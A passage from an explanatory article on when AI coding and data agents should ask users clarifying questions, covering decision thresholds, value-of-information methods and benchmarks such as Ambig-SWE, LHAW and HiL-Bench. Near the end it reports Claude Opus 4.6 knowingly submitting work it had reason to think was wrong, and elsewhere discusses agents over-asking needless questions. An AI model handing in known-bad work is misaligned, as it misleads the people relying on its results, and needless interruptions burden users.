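The relevant *q* is the user's reliability on the questions the agent would ask, which may be lower than their reliability in general. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small "junior" model that can hand its task to a stronger "senior" model. Shaikh tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of coding models, on 257 short programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks, but only 54 (55.7%) of the 97 that the smaller one failed. Setting *q* at 0.81 would therefore have overstated how often the larger model could help when the smaller one needed it. A person's knowledge may overlap less with an agent's than the larger model's does with the smaller one's. The employee may know what "inactive" means although no file records it,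 but not know which of two database tables is out of date.

### Choosing among several questions

An agent often has more than one thing it could ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn Howard's idea into a procedure for language models. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. It then thinks up a few questions, predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, and works out what it would do after each answer. The value of a question is

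(expected result of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected result of the best action now),

averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, updates its probabilities and repeats the process. When no question is worth its cost, it acts.

Suppose the agent gives "no login" a 70% chance and "no purchase" 30%, and a mistake would waste 60 minutes. Acting now has an expected loss of 18 minutes, which a reliable answer would reduce to zero, so the answer is worth 18 minutes. Suppose the agent also thinks the employee is equally likely to want a spreadsheet or a page of text, and a mistake there would waste 1 minute. That answer is worth half a minute. If each question takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask only the first, although a rule based only on confidence would choose the second because the agent is less certain about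 it.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two 2025 models that newer ones have replaced. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness from a list of 15, predicting which flight a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. They compared the procedure with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to stop asking, or asked until their stated confidence passed a set level.

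In one of the paper's examples, the procedure asked more questions when a correct answer was worth more. A correct animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, the procedure stopped after 8 questions and correctly answered alpaca, at only 55% confidence. An agent required to reach 90% confidence would have needed 17 questions to give the same answer. In the diagnosis, the agent with the 90% requirement stopped after 9 questions with the wrong illness, while the procedure asked 13 and got it right.

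Dong and colleagues report that the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the study's 20 conditions, even though they tuned only the alternatives to each condition. Both exceptions were in the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the two highest costs per question. The procedure won at the three lowest costs, by up to 1.36 points. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much the answers would help.

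Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free, which is true only in the narrow sense that nobody has to choose a confidence level. Somebody still has to decide that a diagnosis counts ten times as much as an animal and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05. This is still an improvement, because people can discuss how bad a mistake would be more sensibly than whether 0.8 is the right confidence level. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, however many the agent has already asked, and the agents asked only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

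### Waiting to learn more

So far the agent has chosen between asking now and acting now. In a long task it can often do something else first, such as read another file, and ask later if it still needs to.

Suppose that at step 12 the agent could search the company's policy documents for a definition of "inactive". The search takes the equivalent of 1 minute and has a 50% chance of settling the matter. Asking at once takes 5 minutes. Searching first takes 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 minutes on average, since the agent may still have to ask, so it should search. If the chance of finding a definition were only 10%, searching first would take 5.5 minutes on average, and the agent should ask. Searching first is better when its chance of success is above 1/5, the time for searching divided by the time for asking.

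Shaikh works out a version of this for many steps. At each step, the junior model estimates the probability *b* that it will end up with a correct answer. Handing over costs *γ* and leads to a correct answer with probability *q*, and each further step of its own costs *κ*. If the junior has to choose between handing over now and finishing the job alone, it should hand over at step *t* of *T* when

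*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*) × *κ*/*L*.

The first two terms are the earlier threshold, with *γ* as the cost of asking. The last term is the cost the junior avoids by handing over the remaining steps. It doesn't apply to most check-ins, because the agent still has to do those steps after the user answers.

This formula ignores the option of continuing for one more step and then deciding. Shaikh includes it by working backwards from the last step, where the junior either hands over or answers. At each earlier step, the junior compares the loss from handing over with the loss from one more step plus the average loss from choosing well after that. One more step doesn't change a well-judged probability on average, since good and bad news balance out, but it can still be worth taking because the junior can respond differently to each.

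In a simulation of 40-step tasks, with a senior that was right 90% of the time, the best threshold for handing over started at 0.02, rose slowly to 0.08 and jumped to 0.75 at the last step. Early on, the junior should have handed over only when it was almost sure to fail, because another step cost little and gave it more information. A simpler formula that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% right. The full method handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and cost less. However, Shaikh built the simulation to fit the theory, and the programming test didn't try the changing threshold. Shaikh also shows that the threshold doesn't always rise. If each step costs more than handing over, the junior should hand over immediately.

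In the deletion job, the agent can tolerate a lot of doubt while it is only reading, but it must apply the full threshold before step 40, when waiting is no longer an option. In Shaikh's model, the senior is equally useful at every step, but an agent that builds a list on a wrong guess may have to redo it when the answer arrives. This is a reason to ask earlier than Shaikh's thresholds suggest.

### The thresholds that models use

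Most agents' behaviour implies a threshold for asking, even though nobody programmed one in. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of people's decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, a lender would approve a loan or readers would label a comment toxic.

With each case, the model received a hint and the hint's accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had obtained a loan. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with hints of different accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass half its cases to a person. If a model follows the rule, this accuracy is its ask threshold, which implies how much more weight it gives to a mistake than to a question.

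| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 55% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none fits |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. If each question takes 5 minutes, GPT-5-mini's behaviour would suit mistakes that waste about 10 minutes, and GPT-5-nano's would suit mistakes that waste nearly an hour. Neither is wrong in itself, but a company that replaced one model with the other would unintentionally change how readily its agent asks. Caution also did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than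 the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The estimates are rough because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted straight lines to results that were sometimes far from straight. The estimates also apply only to these model versions. Two models of the same generation from the same company differed by 38 percentage points, so there is little reason to expect a successor to behave like either.

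The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints about accuracy and measured how often each model passed cases on. They took the model's estimate of its own accuracy to be the hinted accuracy at which it had passed cases on equally often. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against a true 78%, but only because underestimates of up to 38 points on some types of case offset overestimates of up to 27 points on others. The measure is indirect, because a model might treat cases without a hint differently for reasons other than confidence.

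The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad a mistake is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as passing the case on, which means a model should act only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and passing the case on, with and without extra reasoning before it answered.

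| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped the Qwen model unless it also reasoned. It helped GPT-5-mini either way, perhaps because that model reasons a little even at its lowest setting. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong, although the model only had to compare two numbers it already had. Training the Qwen model to write out the calculation removed nearly all the errors, but only when the hint supplied the accuracy. Otherwise, the model made up a figure that was usually too high.

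These were single yes-or-no decisions, with the accuracy stated in advance and a person who by definition had the right answer. An agent at step 12 of the deletion job is given no such figure. It must first notice that "inactive" has two meanings, then estimate how likely it is to have picked the right one.

### How much errors in the numbers matter

An agent has to estimate *c*, *L* and *p*, and will get all of them somewhat wrong. Underestimating *L* is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose a mistake would waste 600 minutes but the agent estimates 60. It will act when it is just over 92% sure, at an expected loss of about 50 minutes, to avoid a 5-minute question. If it makes the opposite error, it will ask unnecessarily when it is between 92% and 99% sure, but each question will waste at most 4.5 minutes. An agent that doesn't know *L* should therefore guess high, unless the same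 question comes up so often that the wasted minutes add up.

If *L* could take several values, the agent should use the average rather than the most likely value. Suppose a mistake about "inactive" has a 90% chance of wasting 10 minutes and a 10% chance of wasting 600. The average is 69 minutes, which gives a threshold of 0.93. Using the most likely value would give 0.50.

Errors in *c* can do as much damage. An agent that took Mark's 23 minutes as the time lost to each question would set the threshold for a 60-minute mistake at 0.62 instead of 0.92, and would act on guesses with up to a 38% chance of being wrong.

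A constant error in *p* moves the threshold by the same amount. An agent that overrates its chances by 10 points and aims to ask below 0.92 will ask only when its true chance is below 0.82. Shaikh proves that if the agent uses the threshold at which asking and acting have the same expected loss, the average extra loss per decision is at most *L* times the average error in *p*. With *L* at 600 minutes and an average error of 0.05, the limit is 30 minutes, six times the time lost by asking a question.

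The worst errors come from hard cases that look easy. In another run of the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the junior's failures look exactly like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%. Any threshold that catches these failures also sends the senior many tasks that the junior would have got right. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation partly supports this, but the rule mattered too, since ignoring the value of waiting lowered accuracy by 2.6 points even when the junior's estimates were sound.

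At high stakes, the rule requires a more precise estimate of *p* than anyone can expect. With *L* at 600 minutes, an agent that is 98% sure should ask and one that is 99.5% sure should act. Checking that an agent can tell these apart would take hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes, because even at 98% only one guess in 50 is wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found errors of tens of points on much simpler decisions. Until agents can estimate *p* far more precisely than that, a threshold of 0.99 in practice means asking every time, and a fixed requirement for approval before step 40 would lose very little.

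## Noticing that the instructions leave something out

An agent can apply an ask threshold only if it notices that its task is underspecified, meaning that the instructions omit something needed to do what the user wants. How it should handle the gap depends on where the missing information is and whether it matters. The employee didn't say which database table holds the accounts, but the agent can find out by looking. If no file defines "inactive", only the employee can say what it means. Nobody minds what the report file is called, so the agent can choose a name without asking.

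Missing details can greatly reduce a model's performance, though some omissions do no harm. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compared complete and incomplete prompts in mathematics, medicine and programming. Models scored between 10.9 and 95.3 percentage points higher with the complete ones. On two of the test sets, automatically rewording the incomplete prompts barely helped, because rewording can't supply a missing fact. But *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, failed a programming problem with its full description and solved a version with less detail.

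### Making gaps on purpose

Researchers can measure what a gap costs only if they know what is missing. They therefore usually take a complete task with an automatic test of success, remove some of the information, and run an agent under three conditions:

- *Complete*: the agent gets the original instructions.
- *Reduced*: it gets the shortened instructions and has nobody to ask.
- *Reduced with a user*: it gets the shortened instructions and can question a simulated user who has the originals.

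The drop in success rate when the instructions are reduced measures how much the agent loses by guessing silently. Adding a user who can answer questions shows how much of that loss the agent can recover by asking. Any remaining shortfall comes mostly from questions the agent didn't ask or answers it didn't use well.

### Detecting the gap, asking about it and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests for changes to 12 Python projects. People had already checked that these requests contained enough information. GPT-4o shortened each request to a summary meant to be too vague for an agent to act on, and another copy of GPT-4o played the user. The six models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

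To test detection, the researchers randomly gave each model either the complete request or the summary and checked whether it asked any questions in its first three turns. For mild encouragement, they told the model in the prompt to ask if anything was unclear. For strong encouragement, they told it that success depended on having all the relevant details. In the table, "needless" is the share of complete requests the model asked about, and "missed" is the share of summaries it didn't ask about.

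| Model | Needless, mild | Missed, mild | Needless, strong | Missed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

For most of the models, encouragement reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Llama went from asking about half of all requests to asking about nearly all of them. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it programmed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, reaching 89% accuracy. That score may overstate its ability to notice missing information, because the complete requests were long and full of code and error messages, while the summaries were short and abstract. A model could tell them apart by style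 without working out what was missing.

In the problem-solving test, the prompt told the agents that the user was holding details back and required them to ask, up to three times, so they didn't have to notice on their own that information was missing. Good questions were mostly about what had gone wrong and what the user wanted to happen. For example, one summary described a method that failed when given bytes as input but didn't name it. Sonnet 4 asked which method it was, and the simulated user named it.

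The two Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average, including some the code could have answered, and got only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 wasted questions on technical details that the simulated user didn't know.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, something a capable agent can find out for itself. Sonnet 4 asked for this information in only 12% of cases, compared with about 30% for DeepSeek-V2 and Llama. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13.2% of the tasks when it learned which files to change and 4.6% when it didn't. Missing information that a stronger agent could find by looking may therefore block a weaker one.

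When they had to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the reduced tasks, up to 74% more in relative terms. Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of its rate with complete requests, while Llama's reached only 54%. But Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the relevant files were, received the answer and then searched the whole project anyway.

### Giving the job of noticing to a separate component

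An agent editing code has to keep track of the task while watching for signs that it doesn't fully understand it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use one component to look for missing information and another to explore the project and write the code. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, this arrangement solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

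The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives further results from a June revision of the paper. Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.4% of the complete tasks and 54.8% of the reduced ones when it guessed instead of asking, a loss of 15.6 points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points, and the divided agent recovered 14.6.

The divided agent asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks, averaging three on each. It solved 66% of those 344, compared with about 44% for an agent that couldn't ask. The agent that couldn't ask solved 78% of the other 156, so the divided agent was asking mainly where guessing was likely to fail. On those 156 tasks, the divided agent solved 120 and the other agent solved 121, which suggests that the improvement came from the questions and not from having a second component check the work.

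The 54.8% figure also fits poorly with the idea that nobody could do these tasks without more information, since Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them by guessing. Some of the guesses were presumably good inferences from the code. But the projects are public, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the solutions in training. If so, the measured loss from guessing is too small, because a model can't have memorized the answer to a question about a private customer database.

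### Which kind of information is missing

For LHAW, Pu and colleagues sorted the information they removed into four kinds. The examples here are from the deletion job.

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | What the report should contain |
| Constraint | The rules and limits it must follow | Customers with unpaid invoices must stay |
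| Input | Which data or tools to use | Which of two customer databases is live |
| Context | Background knowledge or special terms | What this company means by "inactive" |

Pu and colleagues had a language model pick out removable pieces of each task and estimate how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. They then used trial runs to sort the gaps into the outcome-critical, divergent and benign classes described earlier. Removing information can also create a different but complete task. If "users aged 18 to 34" becomes "all users", for example, there is no gap to notice. They used another model to find and discard such cases. Of 233 candidates made from office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 had become different tasks.

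The final set has 285 reduced tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro involves changes to large software projects. The models, all from late 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and, on the first two benchmarks only, Claude Opus 4.5. The averages are pass@3 scores.

| Source of the tasks | Complete | Reduced | Reduced with a user |
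|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, scores fell 52 points when agents guessed silently, and asking recovered 29 of those points. But Pu and colleagues deliberately made half of the gaps outcome-critical, so the drop does not estimate how much a typical incomplete instruction lowers scores. The SWE-Bench Pro average combines models that differed widely. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

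Even GPT-5.2's rise from 0% to 71% on the 31 software tasks labelled outcome-critical could be partly luck. Without a user, it solved none of these tasks and all of the other 69, as we would expect if the labels came from its own trial runs. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 without a user. If Pu and colleagues chose these tasks because GPT-5.2 had failed them three times, it would probably have solved some of them on three more attempts, even without a user.

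How a failure looks to the user depends on what the instructions leave out. *AM-Bench* (October 2026) scored task completion and rule compliance separately. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When context was unclear, agents mostly spent more effort, using about 66,600 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) without succeeding more often. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0.

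An unclear constraint is the hardest gap for an absent user to discover. If the employee forgets to say that customers with unpaid invoices must not be deleted, the agent can delete them, finish on time and write a clear report of what it did. In *AM-Bench*'s terms, it would have completed the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar danger in 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in live computer systems. Agents often acted on the wrong target when an instruction didn't make clear what it applied to.

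### Where newer models stand

Newer models still perform much worse when instructions are incomplete, although the tasks have also become harder. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 480 programs from short product descriptions, which averaged 276 tokens, while the full specifications averaged 6,764. Agents could ask up to 16 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests, at 38.2%. GPT-5.5 passed slightly fewer, even though it uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude uncovered 69.6%.

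Peng and colleagues also tested agents on a set of 50 smaller programs, giving them all the available answers at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full specification. A list of separate answers seems harder to build from than one coherent document. This is a reason for an agent on a long task to rewrite its plan after each reply instead of just adding the reply to its history.

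*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the most recent models on 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no limit on the length of the conversation, and then builds the software alone. A job counts as done only if the software passes every test.

| Model | Complete | Reduced | Reduced with a client |
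|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best result with a client, at 67%, but Li and colleagues did not test it with complete instructions, so it is unknown how much of its shortfall came from missing information. The nine models stopped asking questions too soon. On average, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they stopped, although nothing prevented them from continuing and their instructions told them to clear up the important details first.

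The very low scores without a client probably exaggerate the loss from guessing. The tests require the software to accept particular inputs and produce particular outputs, so an agent that makes a sensible choice of its own can fail them all, though a real client might have adapted to that choice.

More capable models still seem to benefit from a dedicated method for asking questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes one that collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-5-mini, this method balanced finding necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than letting the model decide on its own. It also did better than Edwards and Schuster's approach. Each method could ask at most five questions.

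### Do deleted details resemble what people leave out?

Deleting details from an instruction can leave wording that no real user would write. One office task in LHAW originally included the instruction "Make sure all cell values are horizontally centered in their cells". Deleting the key words left "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". An agent that stops to ask about this may have noticed that the sentence is strange, which is easier than noticing that a requirement is missing.

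Replacing details with vague wording, such as "the file", made the tasks harder than deleting the details did. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the office tasks after deletion but 19.2% after vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident assumptions, while an obvious omission may prompt a question. The employee's "inactive" is closer to vague wording, because the instruction seems complete. The 285 published tasks all use deletion, so their results may overstate how often agents would notice that a word like "inactive" is unclear.

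Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real requests that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real requests had more code, error messages, steps for reproducing the bug, links and unfinished sentences. People may paste in what is on their screen and forget to say what they wanted to happen. *RealSWE* (2026) found that the details most worth including are the desired behaviour in a bug-fix request and the motivation in a feature request. It also notes that users may omit these because they haven't worked them out. A simulated user always knows the answer, so most of these tests leave out cases where a question makes the user think about a detail for the first time.

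*ClarEval*, another coding benchmark, offers some evidence that artificial gaps can be realistic. According to the blog post on *Ask or Assume?*, *ClarEval*'s altered problems scored 4.12 for naturalness, compared with 4.25 for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. But an instruction can sound natural without leaving out the same things a real person would.

The alternative is to leave real requests unchanged and work out afterwards what they left out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 163 requests, using the discussions and code changes that followed, and found an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per request. For example, one user reported that a program wrongly trimmed spaces when importing tab-separated files, but didn't mention that comma-separated files should continue to work as before.

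Eighteen combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, solved an average of 31.5% of these tasks. For most combinations, missing an unstated requirement was the most common reason for failure, and such failures made up between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs. The model that classified the failures attributed each one to the earliest mistake it found, so these runs may also have contained later coding errors that would have made them fail anyway.

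Studying natural requests also has limitations. The agents in *SWE-RPG* couldn't ask anyone, so we can't tell how many failures a question would have prevented. Many of the unstated requirements concerned the project's own conventions, which an agent should look up instead of asking about. Zhou and colleagues inferred the requirements from the finished code, so some may have been the programmer's choices that the user would never have noticed.

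### What a test of incomplete tasks rewards

If every task in a test is incomplete and asking carries no penalty, an agent can do well by always asking. In *Ask or Assume?*, Kimi K2.6 and Sonnet 4.5 each solved 69.4% of tasks with the same divided design, but Kimi asked questions on 87% of tasks and Sonnet on 69%. Kimi also asked nearly nine questions per task, compared with Sonnet's three. The success rate doesn't reflect that Kimi would be far more tiresome to work with.

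LHAW's benign gaps, which agents can fill by themselves, are a partial safeguard, and the paper also reports the improvement per question. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from having a user to ask, though Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question. But dividing by the number of questions has the opposite weakness, because an agent could score very well by asking one excellent question and guessing everything else.

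A test of whether agents notice gaps therefore needs complete tasks as well. *Ambig-SWE* includes them, so an agent that always asks is right only half the time. The share of check-ins that are needless still depends on how many tasks are incomplete. With moderate encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on 91% of the summaries and 24% of the complete requests. When half the tasks are incomplete, about one in five of its check-ins is needless. If only one task in ten were incomplete, it would ask about 9 incomplete tasks and 22 complete ones in every 100, so seven in ten of its check-ins would be needless. HiL-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, uses a single score that counts both needless questions and missed ones.

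Models can at least adjust when told how willing the user is to be interrupted. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on 300 MCP-Atlas trials with different descriptions of the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive to interrupt only if guessing would lead to a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and the score rose by 16.7 points. The model kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, so the questions it dropped would have helped less on average than the ones it still asked.

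## Scoring over-asking and under-asking together

The AI data company Scale released HiL-Bench in April 2026. It combines over-asking and under-asking in a single score, called Ask-F1, to avoid rewarding either constant asking or silence.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Suppose a task contains *B* blockers. The agent asks *n* questions, and *T* of them each uncover a different blocker. Its **question precision** *P* is *T*/*n*, the share of its questions that target a real blocker. Its **blocker recall** *R* is *T*/*B*, the share of the blockers it asks about. Over-asking lowers precision and under-asking lowers recall. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

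Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and uncovers four of them. Its precision is 4/50 = 8% and its recall is 4/5 = 80%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An agent that uncovers the same four blockers with five questions scores 80%.

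### How HiL-Bench works

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) took existing tasks with clear instructions and put gaps in those instructions. Of its 300 tasks, 150 are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 come from BIRD, a benchmark where the agent answers questions by writing database queries. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 each.

| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
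|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The query must find "overcrowded" schools, but nothing defines the word |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The "early days of the platform" could be almost any period |
| Contradictory information | 22% | The patients must be both middle-aged and geriatric |

Each blocker has one exact answer, which the agent can neither guess nor find in the files. Every task also had to pass two checks, according to Scale Labs' rules and rankings page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Agents that couldn't ask questions had to fail the task more than 95% of the time, which rules out lucky guesses. At least one model had to succeed at least 85% of the time when given all the answers, so that failures would come from the missing information and not from the task's difficulty.

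Most of the gaps aren't visible in the instructions. For example, an agent might explore a database of schools and find seven similar columns of ratings, with nothing to indicate which one is the overall rating. When the designers prevented an agent from exploring, its blocker recall fell from 63% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers. However, some of the drop may be because HiL-Bench gives no credit for broad questions, which are the only kind an agent can ask before it has seen the database.

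The simulated user is an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the blockers and their answers. If the agent asks directly about a blocker on the list, it gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets only the words "irrelevant question". This makes the results repeatable and prevents an agent from getting answers by asking "What else should I know?"

It also makes the simulated user stricter than a person. The simulated user matches each question to at most one blocker, so an agent that asks about two gaps in one message gets credit for only one. In a comparison with human labels, it accepted 91% of the relevant questions. A sensible question about something that isn't on the list of blockers counts as needless, even if a real user would gladly answer it.

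### What the models did

At launch, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the coding tasks when they had every answer from the start. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best scores were 38% on the database tasks and 12% on the coding tasks. The table gives later results, including some for newer models. "Solved" means pass@3, and all the numbers are percentages.

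| Model | Database: precision / recall | Ask-F1 | Solved | Coding: precision / recall | Ask-F1 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 / 52 | 59 | 27 | 43 / 55 | 48 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 / 61 | 57 | 39 | 26 / 35 | 30 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65 / 43 | 52 | 29 | 55 / 14 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 / 59 | 44 | 35 | 48 / 36 | 41 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 / 23 | 32 | 17 | 52 / 27 | 36 | 1 |
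| GLM-5.1 | 21 / 55 | 31 | 33 | 30 / 27 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 / 14 | 22 | 5 | 57 / 24 | 33 | 2 |

Nearly all the models solved a larger share of the database tasks than of the coding tasks. Scale Labs suggests that models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap in a coding task with the usual choice, whereas they more easily recognize an undefined business term as a gap.

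A good Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee that an agent will solve the task. On the database tasks, GLM-5.1's Ask-F1 was little more than half of GPT-5.5's, but it solved more of them. One reason is that a correct solution needs every blocker resolved. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the database blockers. If a task has four blockers and the chances of uncovering each are independent, Claude would uncover all four in 14% (0.61⁴) of its attempts. It would do so in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, compared with the 39% of tasks it actually solved.

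Elfeki and colleagues also analysed more than 3,600 failed runs and found that each model family tended to fail in its own way. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only one question per database task, although those tasks averaged four blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too vague to get an answer.

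Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 noticed it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", runs in which a model pursued the wrong goal or handed in work it had reason to think was wrong. That 45% is nine database runs out of 20, and Claude had no way to ask in those runs, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about Claude. When Claude could ask, it still submitted work it knew was bad in eight runs out of 20.

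### Instructions, products and newer models

If a model doesn't notice gaps, telling it to ask when it is unsure should help little, but stronger instructions can help a lot. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products instead of the plain research software used for the rankings. With its standard settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%. Adding an extra tool for asking and a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask raised this to 53%, and raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, raised its score only from 3% to 15%.

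These results show that an Ask-F1 score or a pass rate measures the whole product, including its instructions, and not just the model. They also show how an agent can do well on HiL-Bench by learning a bad habit. One instruction was that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough" as a reason not to ask. That is good advice on HiL-Bench, where the answers are never in the files, but in an ordinary project it would lead the agent to ask the employee many questions it could have answered by reading.

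Newer models do much better. In the Scale Labs ranking that includes models from November 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are over four points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3%. The ranking doesn't label its scores, but those of several older models closely match their earlier pass@3 results, such as 9.7% for GPT-5.4.

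Part of the rise probably comes from a change in the test or in how Scale runs it, because Claude Opus 4.6's combined pass@3 went from 24% in the earlier results to 38.3% with no explanation. But the best newer models score twice as high as Opus 4.6 does now. At least some of them still do worse on HiL-Bench than on tasks with complete instructions. Claude Opus 5 scores 57% on HiL-Bench, while Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* gives it 99.4% on a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete. This comparison is rough, since half of HiL-Bench consists of database tasks and Opus 5 ran in different software on the two tests.

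The new ranking has no Ask-F1 scores, so it doesn't show how many needless questions the newer models asked.

### What Ask-F1 leaves out

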